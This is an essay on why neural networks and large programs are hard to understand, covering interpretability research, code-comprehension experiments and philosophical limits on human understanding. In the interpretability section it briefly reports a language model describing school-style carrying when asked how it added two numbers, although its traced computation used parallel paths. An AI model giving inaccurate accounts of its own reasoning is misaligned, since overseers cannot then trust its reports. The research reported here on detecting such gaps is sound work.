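A language model is a neural network. In *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, Boge and Grünke trace the opacity of simulations to complexity and treat the opacity of neural networks separately. Each small step in a network is no harder than a line of the squaring program. A unit called a neuron receives some numbers, multiplies each by a fixed number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. A common function leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

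Suppose a neuron has the weights 0.5, −1 and 0.25, and receives the inputs 2, 1 and 3. The total is

0.5 × 2 + (−1) × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1 − 1 + 0.75 = 0.75,

so the neuron passes on 0.75. If the middle input rises from 1 to 3, the total falls to −1.25 and the neuron passes on 0. Most neurons also add a constant before applying the function. The results become inputs to further neurons, and the last ones give the network's answer.

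Even a network with two such neurons can do something that none of its weights reveals. Write r for the function that replaces negative numbers with 0, and consider two small networks with inputs x and y:

A = r(x + y) − 2 × r(x + y − 1)

B = r(x − y) + r(y − x)

| x | y | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |

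When each input is 0 or 1, both networks compute whether the inputs differ. No single weight makes this comparison. The weight of −2 in network A contributes to it only because of what the two neurons before it compute. The networks also compute the same answers in different ways, so correct answers on 0s and 1s would not reveal that A is wrong when both inputs are ½.

A person can work out in a few minutes what these two networks do. Each neuron in a large network either passes its total on or blocks it, like the either-or choices in Dijkstra's lift program. The lift program's choices were independent, but in a network with many layers nearly every choice depends on nearly all the earlier ones. Someone who knows every weight can calculate the output for any input, given enough time, but still has no short account of how outputs depend on inputs.

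### Is the training rule easier to understand?

Nobody chooses the weights of a large network by hand. A training program starts with random weights and adjusts them after each example, or after each small batch. It measures the error, works out how the error would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the error.

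Suppose the neuron above should have given 1 instead of 0.75, and the error is the square of the difference. The slope of the error for each weight is then −0.5 times that weight's input. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weights change from 0.5, −1 and 0.25 to 0.51, −0.995 and 0.265. The same inputs now give 0.82, which is closer to 1.

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording (2019) pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define and train a network that recognises objects. The trained network has millions of weights, which contain what it has learned about the appearance of many kinds of object. They argued that such networks are far easier to understand through the code that creates them than through their weights. They conjectured that the same is true of brains, and suggested that neuroscientists should pay more attention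 to learning and development.

The short training code does not replace the long list of weights, because the weights also depend on the training examples. A person who understands the training rule knows why training tends to reduce errors, but doesn't know which features of a photograph make the trained network classify it as a cat.

Stein and Raidl (2026) argue in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that training itself is poorly understood, even though researchers have complete access to it. They compare training with complex systems in nature and find three sources of difficulty in understanding it.

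Training can be very sensitive to how it starts. A formula from population biology that repeatedly replaces x with 4x(1 − x) is a simple illustration of such sensitivity. Ten rounds starting from 0.51 give about 0.530, but ten starting from 0.52 give about 0.996. In networks, the method for choosing the random starting weights matters most. In one experiment, a network learned with one method and failed to learn with another, although the two methods differed in only one number.

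The weights also feed back on one another, because the slope for each weight depends on all the others, and changing one weight alters the slopes for the rest. Stein and Raidl suggest that this feedback may be why researchers struggle to find a useful theory of how the weights of realistic networks change, and why they rely so much on experiments.

Finally, the result depends on the training examples and their order. In one study, researchers changed a single training image too slightly for people to see, and the trained network changed its answer on 16 of 30 test images.

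Stein and Raidl conclude that learning is opaque because of its structure, not because of a lack of access or cognitive limits, and that some of this opacity may be irreducible. The claim about cognitive limits is hard to square with their own standard. For two of the three sources of opacity, they count a scientist as understanding a process if she can foresee its general behaviour without exact calculation and can control it. How much she can foresee this way depends partly on her abilities.

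Their argument also does not refute Lillicrap and Kording, who compared the training rule with the trained network. The rule can be easier to understand than the network even if its consequences are hard to predict, just as Conway's rule is easier to understand than the thousand ticks of the R-pentomino. Stein and Raidl themselves suggest looking for a coarser level of description, at which training might be simpler.

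### A microchip on the neuroscientist's bench

Researchers who study a trained network or a brain usually can't tell whether their methods have found the right explanation, because nobody knows it. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording avoided this problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by studying a device that engineers already understood. They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, a processor from the 1970s, while it ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They then treated the chip as a brain and the games as its behaviour.

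Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording similarly disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. Transistors form parts of simple circuits, such as those that add two digits, and a game fails if it needs the damaged circuit, so a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong is not necessarily specialized for that game.

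Jonas and Kording also tried methods that look for patterns in the chip's recorded activity. Some transistors switched on and off in step with the brightness of the last point drawn on the screen, much as some nerve cells respond to brightness, but this revealed little about what the transistors did. A method for summarising the activity of the whole chip picked out the clock signal and the signal that controls reading from and writing to memory. Both signals are real, but a person could recognise them in the results only because she already knew about them. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found interesting structure without revealing how the chip processes information.

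One objection is that methods that fail on the chip might still work on brains. The 6502 has little redundancy and engineers designed it to run any program, so losing one transistor can be fatal in a way that losing one nerve cell is not. Another objection is that video games are poor experiments. Someone who could run her own short programs on the chip, such as one that only adds, would learn much more than someone who watched it run Donkey Kong.

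Both objections are fair, and the second suggests a remedy. But neither justifies the conclusions that the standard methods gave for the chip. Jonas and Kording had perfect recordings of every part, which no neuroscientist has, so a lack of data cannot explain why the methods failed.

### Taking a trained network apart

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what procedure a network follows by studying its weights and activity. They can record everything and change any part, as Jonas and Kording could, and they can also choose the network's inputs.

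One of the clearest successes of mechanistic interpretability involves a small network that adds on a clock face with 113 hours. On such a clock, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 is 113 + 37. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). It first memorised these and failed on the rest, but much later in training it could do them all.

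Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns each number into an angle, as a clock does. For a whole number k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network represents the angle by its sine and cosine and combines two numbers using a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).

The network then gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With k = 1 alone, the answer next to the right one would score 0.998, so a small error could make the network choose the wrong answer. The network mainly uses k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and its neighbour scores about −2.

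Just as the pebble borders explain the squaring program, this explanation shows why the network's method works for sums that were not in its training data, and what would go wrong if someone removed one of the five components. Nanda and colleagues tested the explanation by removing parts of the network's activity, and found that the network needed the components they had identified.

However, the explanation does not cover every network that learns the task. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some networks with a slightly different design add in a different way. Everyone also knew the right answers to this task in advance, whereas nobody has a formula to look for in most of what a language model does.

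In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a method for tracing part of the computation in one of its language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Single neurons in such models often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the first. It has about 30 million components, called features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers could then diagram which features affected which others.

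When researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a diagram of its computation showed features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin. To test this, they replaced the Texas activity with activity for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". In another case, the model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer, and the other computed its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

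Anthropic's researchers reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the diagrams covered only a fraction of the computation. Reading one took a few hours for a prompt of only tens of words. At three hours each, a thousand prompts would take one person more than a year of eight-hour days. Each diagram also explains only one answer to one prompt, so reading it is more like following one path through a program than summarising all its paths.

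Another approach is to train networks that are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a language model's weights to be 0, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For several simple tasks, they could then isolate a small part of the network that performed the task and explain how it worked. The sparser networks were less capable for their size, and the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Stein and Raidl suspect that building networks to be interpretable from the outset may be the only way to reduce their opacity, which would make this trade-off between readability and capability very important.

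### Short proofs and tight proofs

A plausible explanation of a network may be wrong or leave out most of what matters. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jason Gross and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring how good an explanation is by using it to prove that the network gives the right answer on at least a certain share of inputs. A proof is compact if checking it takes little computation, and tight if the share it guarantees is close to the true one.

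One study examined small networks that pick the largest of several numbers. With four numbers, each from 0 to 63, there are 64<sup>4</sup>, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but the proof is long and requires no understanding of how the network works.

A shorter proof has to use facts about how the network works. These networks give more weight to larger numbers and then copy the number with the most weight. Someone who knows this can check how the network's weights act on small groups of numbers and infer what happens with all four. If she needs to examine only combinations of three numbers, she has 64<sup>3</sup>, or 262,144, cases to check. But she has to assume the worst about everything she does not examine, so the accuracy the proof guarantees is usually lower than the network's true accuracy.

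Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on networks trained from 151 random starts. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful accounts of how the network worked led to tighter guarantees. This fits Wilkenfeld's idea that understanding is a kind of compression, and has the advantage that a computer can check the result.

The main obstacle was a build-up of small errors with no pattern. Suppose an explanation of the weights leaves out 1,000 small effects, each of which changes a score by up to 0.01. If their directions are random, they will mostly cancel and change the score by about 0.3 in total. A short proof cannot rule out that they all act in the same direction, so it must allow for a change of 10, which may be enough to make the guarantee worthless. The proof can therefore fail even when the network works well and the explanation is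 right about everything that has a pattern.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) used the method to judge rival explanations of how trained networks combine two shuffles of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had offered conflicting explanations, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either. With their own explanation, they could guarantee at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained, in about a third of the time it takes to try every input. The other networks may work differently, or their leftover errors may be too large.

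### How hard is it to find the right part?

To explain a network, researchers often begin by isolating a circuit, a part of the network that does a certain job on its own. They usually want the smallest such part because it is the easiest to study. A network with 100 neurons has 2<sup>100</sup> possible parts, which is too many to try them all.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham asked whether any method can avoid that search. They proved that many versions of the problem are intractable, even for simple layered networks. Finding the smallest circuit that preserves a network's answer is at least as hard as finding an input that makes a set of connected "and", "or" and "not" gates output 1. Many of these problems stay hard even when researchers limit features such as circuit size or accept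 an approximate answer.

Some less ambitious questions are easy to answer. Suppose a researcher removes the neurons of a 1,000-neuron network in a fixed order. The whole network gives the right answer, and with no neurons left it does not, so at some point removing one more neuron must make it fail. She can find such a point in about ten tests by repeatedly halving the range. The neurons left just before that point form a circuit that gives the right answer and contains at least one neuron it needs, though it may also contain hundreds of unnecessary ones.

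The hardness results concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier to analyze. Researchers already use fast methods that often find small circuits. But when such a method returns a circuit of 200 neurons, they generally have no practical way to tell whether a circuit of 20 would have been enough.

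## How well people understand the programs they read

Ordinary code, unlike the weights of a trained network, is meant to be read, because programmers or their colleagues will have to correct and extend it later. If people can understand large programs at all, ordinary code should be the easiest kind for them to understand. Researchers have tested how well people understand it, mostly with programs that fit on a few pages.

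### Following a program in one's head

Tracing a program means executing it mentally on a given input. In *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*, Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021) ran four experiments on the memory this takes. For each, they recruited 15 people online who could already trace simple Python programs, and told them not to use pen and paper.

In one experiment, participants saw ten pairs such as "x = 4" for two seconds each and then had to give the value for each name. They recalled an average of 6.5 values when the names were single letters and 7.2 when the names were ordinary nouns, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A third of the participants averaged nine or more.

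Another experiment added arithmetic. Participants saw a program one line at a time, such as "t = x − 1", typed in the new value and could not look back. Any line might use any earlier value, so by the eleventh and last line they had ten to remember. On average they got as far as line 8. Arithmetic mistakes tended to come around line 3 or 4. Around line 7, people more often gave an answer that would have been right for a different variable. For example, if x is 7, t is 6 and b is 13, someone who answers 1 for x − b has probably used t instead of b. A person who makes this mistake has remembered the numbers but forgotten which variable each belongs to. Crichton and colleagues classified 53 of the 101 errors this way. That count may be too high, because the more values there are, the more wrong answers will match a mix-up by accident.

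Having the text available doesn't remove the problem. When participants could uncover any line by pointing at it, they worked from the top down in 45 per cent of trials, as a computer would. In the rest, they started from the last line and looked up each value when they needed it. Those who worked backwards returned to each line 1.37 more times on average, presumably because they forgot why they needed the value.

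These programs were random sums with no purpose, so a reader could do little except trace their execution. A reader who knows what a program is for can often skip most of the tracing.

### Experts and beginners

Fix, Wiedenbeck and Scholtz (1993), in *Mental Representations of Programs by Novices and Experts*, used a program that did have a purpose, which was to handle student records. It had 135 lines of Pascal, divided into a main program and nine subprograms (procedures and functions). Twenty professionals with a median of seven years' experience and 20 students who had just finished a first course each studied it for 15 minutes. The researchers then took the text away and asked questions, some of which appear below with the average scores.

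| Task | Experts | Novices | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe what the whole program does | 6.15 | 5.50 | 7 |
| List the names of the procedures | 4.25 | 2.85 | 7 |
| Say which procedures call which others | 6.03 | 3.40 | 7 |
| Say what fairly complex pieces of code do | 3.7 | 1.7 | 4 |
| Explain how two procedures achieve their goals | 2.90 | 0.85 | 4 |
| Identify the same data under different names | 3.55 | 1.43 | 7 |

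The first two differences could be due to chance, but the others are too large for that. The novices noticed what the program did nearly as well as the experts. The names in the code were meaningful, and a reader can learn a lot from a procedure's name without working out what the procedure does. The novices lacked mainly the connection between the program's purpose and the code that achieved it. Better memory does not fully explain the experts' advantage, since they were not reliably better at listing names.

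Experts have an advantage partly because they recognise familiar patterns. An expert sees several lines that go through a list and keep the largest number found so far, and remembers them as one chunk, "find the maximum". Recognising patterns helps less with connections between distant parts of a program. In a three-page program, even the experts recognised a value only about half the time when it passed from one procedure to another and its name changed.

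Some of the experts found the task strange because they did not know what to look for. At work, they read code to fix a fault or make a change. Fix and colleagues therefore claim only that experts *can* build such a detailed picture of a program, not that they always do.

### What developers say about large systems

Professional programmers often work on systems thousands of times longer. Levy and Feitelson, in *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems*, interviewed 11 experienced developers, managers and architects (the people who design a system's overall structure), then surveyed 56 people in similar jobs, including eight of the interviewees. They asked how many members of a team understand its system well. The most common estimate was about 20 per cent for teams of up to a few dozen, and at least two people for teams of up to four.

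The developers distinguished knowing what a component does from knowing how it works. They were often content to know what it does, and some tried to avoid learning more than they had to. One called automated tests an "automation of understanding", because a programmer can change code she only partly understands and run the tests to see whether anything else has broken. Others pointed out that the systems changed too fast to be worth studying deeply.

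Finding some faults still requires a view of the whole system. One manager described an object-tracking system that performed worse than it should have because another part of the system, which controlled the camera's exposure, adjusted badly to changes in the light. Someone who knew only the tracking code could have studied it without ever finding the cause.

The figure of 20 per cent is an opinion, and there is reason to think it is too high. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets, write out a full explanation of how some of them work, and then rate their understanding again. The ratings fell. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and found much less overconfidence about facts, stories and procedures. The illusion was strongest for devices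 whose parts people can see. Someone looking at a zip can work out a little of the mechanism on the spot, and may mistake this for knowledge they already had.

A program's text is entirely visible, so programmers may also overestimate how well they understand it. A developer in Levy and Feitelson's study said that the best way to find out whether someone understands something is to ask them. Rozenblit and Keil's results suggest asking them to explain it instead. But programmers, unlike people who use zips, often discover a misunderstanding when a change based on it fails.

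### Does the understanding leave with the programmers?

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' minds, and that the program's text is a by-product. He took this sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has the theory of a program can explain how the program relates to the aspects of the world it deals with, say why each part of it is as it is, and see how best to change it when new demands arise.

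Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a particular machine. The group that wrote it gave a second group, which wanted to extend it, the full program text with notes, a long written discussion of the design, and personal advice. Even so, the second group several times proposed patches that would have spoiled the design, when they could have used facilities it already provided. The first group saw the problem immediately and suggested simple alternatives that fitted the existing structure. Years later, after other programmers had taken over without the first group's guidance, Naur found that additions had made much of the original structure ineffective.

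He concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if it still runs. He considered it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from the documents alone, and advised a new team to consider writing a new program instead.

Levy and Feitelson's interviews support part of this. The developers they interviewed described knowledge that nobody can reconstruct from the code, such as what its author assumed or why she rejected an alternative. Levy and Feitelson call this knowledge "unboxable" and say that a project usually loses it when a developer leaves without writing it down. One developer said that nobody understood the philosophy of a certain module in his project anymore, although people could still fix bugs in it. In the survey, respondents mostly agreed that understanding code may require information from outside it.

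But this doesn't show that recovery is impossible. Levy and Feitelson think good notes on the author's intentions can preserve such knowledge, though Naur thought no notes would be enough. The experts in the 1993 experiment had no documentation, yet after 15 minutes they could say a good deal about how the parts of the program served its goals. The program was short and built from operations familiar to them, so they could supply much of the theory themselves.

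Naur's claim also combines reasons why a program works with reasons why its author wrote it that way. Reasons of the first kind may be very hard to recover, but the text contains everything needed. A reader who had never heard of the author could work out from the squaring program's text why its outputs are squares, and could discover the pebble borders. Naur is right that the text is not enough for the second kind. A reader cannot learn from it whether the author wanted to teach arithmetic or order floor tiles, or why he avoided multiplication. A programmer who has to change the program needs both kinds of reason, since she must know what it is supposed to do as well as what it does.

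### Michie's human window

Even when a program's authors have explained all their reasons, its form may suit machines better than people. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, studied this problem in chess. He observed that a program can trade storage against calculation, from looking up answers in a large table to storing very little and working out each answer from scratch. People are bad at both extremes. Michie used the term "human window" for the range between them, where a program requires neither too much memory nor too much calculation.

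Take the endgame in which one player has a king and a pawn and the other has only a king. Because the board is symmetrical, it is enough to consider 24 squares for the pawn. With 64 squares for each king and either player to move, that gives

24 × 64 × 64 × 2 = 196,608

entries in a table that records whether each position is a win. A computer can store the table in 24 kilobytes, but a person would have to learn nearly 200,000 arbitrary bits. At the other extreme, a program could store only the rules of chess and try every line of play. If each player had five moves to choose from, looking ten moves ahead for both sides would mean checking 5<sup>20</sup> lines, or about 95 trillion.

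To tell whether a lone king can catch a pawn, a chess player imagines a square with one side running from the pawn to the far edge of the board. If the king can step inside the square on the next move, the king will catch the pawn, unless the other king interferes or the pawn can still make its initial double step. This rule covers thousands of positions and takes a few seconds to apply.

Programs that learn from examples may not find such rules. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) describes early systems that learned to classify chess endgames with decision trees, which are branching series of questions about a position. The trees were so complex that chess experts struggled to understand them, even though researchers had chosen the board features used in the questions.

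### Learning from a program that a machine wrote

In 1988 Michie proposed a demanding test for machine learning. A system passes if it can teach people what it has learned, so that they do better than they would by studying the same examples themselves. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues ran the first such test, with 43 cognitive science students.

The students read about an invented chemistry in which two kinds of reaction turn some substances into others. They also saw ten examples of pairs of substances, each labelled as "exothermic" or not. The correct rule was that a pair is exothermic if one substance leads to the other in exactly two reactions, of either kind. This rule has the same structure as "grandparent", with the two kinds of reaction in place of "father of" and "mother of", but the students did not know that. Only one of the 22 students who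 had to find the rule themselves succeeded.

The other 21 then answered seven questions about new pairs and averaged 1.76 correct answers. After reading four lines of code that a learning program had produced from the examples, they averaged 5.24 on a similar set. A separate group of 21 who saw the code immediately averaged 4.33, which was not reliably different.

The code clearly helped, but a student could answer the questions by following it, just as a clerk can produce squares. An earlier experiment by the same team came closer to testing whether readers notice what such code does. The team gave 78 students four short programs that defined family relations, each under the meaningless name "p", and asked them to answer seven questions and suggest a proper name.

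| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Their score | Score of those who named it wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

Students who misnamed the first three relations still got most of the answers right, so they could execute the programs without noticing which relations the programs defined. This was much harder with "ancestor", although its program is short. It defines an ancestor as a parent, or a parent of an ancestor, so a reader has to use the definition again while applying it. But the students always saw this program last and may have been tired.

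Asking students to think of a good name for the program before they answered the questions did not generally raise their scores. Students who found the right name probably did so because they had already understood the program.

### When an explanation makes people worse

Ai and colleagues asked whether a correct machine-learned program could also do harm. They defined the effect of an explanation on a group as

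E = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy after studying the examples alone,

so an explanation is harmful if E is negative. They then proposed a "cognitive window" with two conditions. If P is the learned program, they conjectured that

1. E < 0 if |S| > B, where B = m<sup>n</sup>p<sup>(1+j)n</sup>;
2. E ≤ 0 if Cog(P, x) ≥ Cog(P<sub>0</sub>, x) for the questions x that people have to answer.

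The first condition concerns learning the program, which it models as a search through a set S of |S| possible programs. Each program consists of clauses, or single rules, built from m patterns and p basic ideas, with at most j requirements per clause. n is the largest number of clauses that everyone in the group can take in, and B is the number of programs with n clauses.

Under the second condition, an explanation should not help if applying it takes at least as much work as applying P<sub>0</sub>, a program that solves the problem with as few basic ideas as possible. This work, called Cog, is the number of symbols in everything a program processes when executed on a question. For example, finding one legal move in noughts and crosses has a Cog of 34: 12 for the question, 21 for the positions before and after the move, and 1 for recording success.

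Ai and colleagues first tried ordinary noughts and crosses on three groups of people and found no consistent effect, perhaps because many of the adults already played well. They then disguised it as the Island Game, in which players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands, each territory marked with one or more resources. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. These winning combinations correspond exactly to the winning lines of noughts and crosses, but few people would recognise them.

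The learning program produced rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The rules rely on pairs. A pair is two of a player's pieces in a winning line whose third place is empty. To win in two moves, for example, a player should leave herself with two pairs and her opponent with none, since the opponent can block only one.

Participants answered 15 questions before a short training session and 15 after it, five for each kind of win. Half of them saw explanations based on the learned rules during training, and the others saw only which moves were correct. From 90 people recruited online, Ai and colleagues analysed 58 with middling initial scores, 29 in each group:

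| Winning in | Effect of the explanations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| One move | No clear difference | – |
| Two moves | Better than the unaided group | 0.028 |
| Three moves | Worse after the explanations | 0.005 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect.

The window predicts this pattern. Using the rule for winning in one move takes at least as much work as looking for the winning move. The rule for two moves is short and saves work. The rule for three moves has seven clauses. In this game m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so B is 32<sup>n</sup>. Ai and colleagues used people's written descriptions of their strategies to estimate that n was 2 for people recruited online and 4 for a group of university students. That makes B 1,024 for the first group and about a million for the second, both far below the roughly 34 billion possible programs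 of seven clauses.

The evidence for harm is weaker than this close fit suggests. Ai and colleagues estimated n from the same round of experiments they used it to explain, so the bound was not an independent prediction. The comparison among the students involved only two unaided people and seven with explanations, and showed no significant effect. There was also little sign of harm on the three-move positions for which participants described their strategies in writing. Online, the unaided group chose the right move in 52 per cent of these positions and the aided group in 48 per cent, while among the students the aided group did slightly better. These figures are only a rough guide, because the researchers mostly picked positions that people found difficult.

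It is still plausible that a partial explanation can be worse than none, if a person abandons a method that worked fairly well for one she can't fully remember. Teaching in stages may prevent this. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught people with no background in programming to sort objects by weight using a balance. Those who learned to merge two sorted rows into one before learning to sort understood sorting better than those who learned to sort first. Some rediscovered how to sort by dividing the objects into small groups, sorting each group and merging the results. Parts of a program may therefore fit inside the window even when the whole program does not.

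### Chess concepts for grandmasters

The rules in these experiments were short, and a learning program had produced them in readable form. AlphaZero, a chess program that surpassed human players by playing against itself, stores what it learned in the weights of a neural network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a method to extract chess concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters, using positions that illustrate each concept. All four became better at solving such positions.

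This suggests that people can learn some of the knowledge in a network even when they could never read its weights. The study had only four players, so it is hard to say how large the benefit is or how much of it came from practice with unusual positions. The result also applies only to the concepts the method extracted, so it gives little indication of what share of AlphaZero's knowledge a person could acquire. Finding the right move also doesn't show that a grandmaster knows why it is right. Schut and colleagues claim only that AlphaZero *may* have knowledge beyond what people already knew.

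### Code written by AI

When a language model writes a program, perhaps no person has its theory in Naur's sense, even on the day it is finished. Recent experiments have examined how this affects the people who request the code and those who later work on it.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete a task with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. This half did not finish significantly faster, and in a quiz immediately afterwards they averaged 50 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the others. Those who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do much better in the quiz than those who just had it write the code.

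Yunhan Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehension-Performance Gap in GenAI-Assisted Brownfield Programming*, had 18 graduate students add features to an existing program, both with and without an AI assistant. The students worked faster with the assistant and their code passed more tests, but they understood the existing program no better. Unlike in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the assistant did not reduce understanding, but the students' success with it would have been a poor guide to how much they understood.

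Beginners struggle to read the code. In *"I Would Have Written My Code Differently"*, Yangtian Zi and colleagues (2025) tested 32 students from introductory courses on functions written by a language model. The students succeeded in only 32.5 per cent of 160 attempts. The study didn't include functions written by people for comparison, so it doesn't show that the students struggled because a model wrote the code. Novices also found the 1993 Pascal program hard.

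A larger experiment, reported in *Echoes of AI* (2025), did make such a comparison. Markus Borg and colleagues studied 151 programmers, nearly all of them professionals. Some added a feature to a web application, either with or without AI assistance, and others then developed the results further without AI. The second group did not take significantly longer with the code that AI had helped to write.

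These results are compatible, because AI-assisted code may be as easy for a newcomer to work with as any other code even if the person who requested it knows less about it than if she had written it herself. A team could then lose what Naur called the theory of the program without anyone leaving. However, all these tasks were small, and a programmer who does not understand one feature can usually reread its code. Catching up on a system that has grown this way for years is much harder.

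### From 135 lines to ten million

The experts in the 1993 experiment had 15 minutes for a 135-line program, or nine lines a minute. At that rate, the ten million lines that Cherniak mentions for the missile shield would take about 18,500 hours, or more than nine years of full-time work. Even this estimate assumes that effort grows only in proportion to length. The short program had ten parts, which can form 45 pairs. Ten million lines divided into parts of the same size would form about 270 billion pairs, and a reader cannot know in advance which parts affect each other.

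Difficulties that appear in small programs should therefore remain in large ones unless something relieves them. Someone who confuses seven variables on one page will not do better with 7,000. But the experts' good grasp of three pages does not show that they could understand a large system. Levy and Feitelson argue that understanding a large system is a different activity, which depends more on the system's structure and the reasons for it than on individual lines.

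Short sessions can also understate how well people can understand a program. At work, programmers have years to learn a system, and they can take notes, run the code and ask colleagues. Several of Levy and Feitelson's developers said that people learn a system best by fixing small faults in it. Programmers also don't need to read everything. Levy and Feitelson cite a programmer who was trying to understand a system of 500,000 lines and found that about 25,000 were critical to understanding the whole. At nine lines a minute, he could have read those in 46 hours.

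In a better test, people who have worked on a large system for years would predict in writing what a proposed change will do, and then make the change. The test would take months, and a company would have to agree to have its programmers' mistakes recorded.

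## Whether the limits are permanent

A test like that would measure how well people understand large programs today, but not whether they might do better with new ideas, more time or better tools. Some philosophers think parts of the world will always be beyond human understanding, while the physicist David Deutsch argues that people can understand anything any other being could.

### Theories that no human could form

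The philosopher Colin McGinn calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if none of its ways of forming concepts could lead it to understand that theory. A dog's mind, for example, is closed to the properties of electrons, and no training would change that. McGinn thinks human minds are closed in the same way to the correct explanation of how brains produce consciousness, and to the answers to other old problems such as free will. He believes these problems have ordinary scientific answers that people cannot reach.

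Many gaps in knowledge are not cases of closure. Nobody can observe what lies beyond the edge of the visible universe, but Vlerick and Boudry point out that a far more intelligent species could not do so either. They also exclude whatever people will never find out because they lack the time or resources. The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly distinguishes problems, which people can solve in principle, from mysteries, which they cannot, and closure concerns only mysteries.

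McGinn thinks people understand things by identifying simple elements and the laws by which they combine. He claims that nobody can explain in this way how the brain's parts produce conscious states, which would account for philosophers' long failure to explain consciousness. On his view, anyone who feels they have solved the problem has accepted a false theory.

Vlerick and Boudry answer that McGinn shows at most that the true theory would never feel clear to people, which would not stop them from finding it. To prove that the theory is closed to human minds, he would have to show that no future research could produce it, but he takes almost no interest in brain research. He also accepts that physicists have found true theories that are extremely counterintuitive. Vlerick and Boudry seem right that McGinn's argument fails, though they don't claim that human minds can find every true theory.

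Their reply works for theories that are short and strange, such as quantum mechanics. A trained network with a trillion parameters poses the opposite problem. Each step is simple arithmetic, but a true description of what the whole network does may be too long for anyone to survey. Someone who cannot survey it lacks the coherent set of true beliefs that Vlerick and Boudry require for understanding, as well as a feeling of clarity.

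McGinn's argument does not cover this case either. A program consists of simple elements that combine by exact rules, which is what he thinks human minds are good at. Under Chomsky's distinction between problems and mysteries, a program that would take 50,000 years to read is still a problem. But nobody will live long enough to read it, so a limit that does not exist in principle can still be permanent in practice.

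Closure might still matter if a program had a short summary that relied on a concept people could not form. Probably no one could give an example, since stating the concept would require having it. Four grandmasters did learn from AlphaZero's positions, which is weak evidence that people can form at least some of a machine's concepts.

### Deutsch's universality argument

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that no such barrier exists. His argument begins with computers, and one can set it out like this:

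1. Whatever happens in a mind when it understands something is a physical process.
2. A universal computer can reproduce any physical process, given enough time and storage.
3. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any program that a universal computer can run, given enough time and storage.
4. So a person can carry out whatever happens in any mind that understands something.
5. So people can understand whatever any mind can understand.

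If this is right, the cleverest alien or machine could differ from people only in speed and memory, and people can increase both with tools. Deutsch thinks that to believe in a barrier that no amount of speed or memory would remove is in effect to appeal to the supernatural.

The second premise is a principle that Deutsch proposed in the 1980s. Many physicists find it plausible, but nobody has proved it for all of physics. The third premise is hard to dispute, because a schoolchild could carry out each step of a program.

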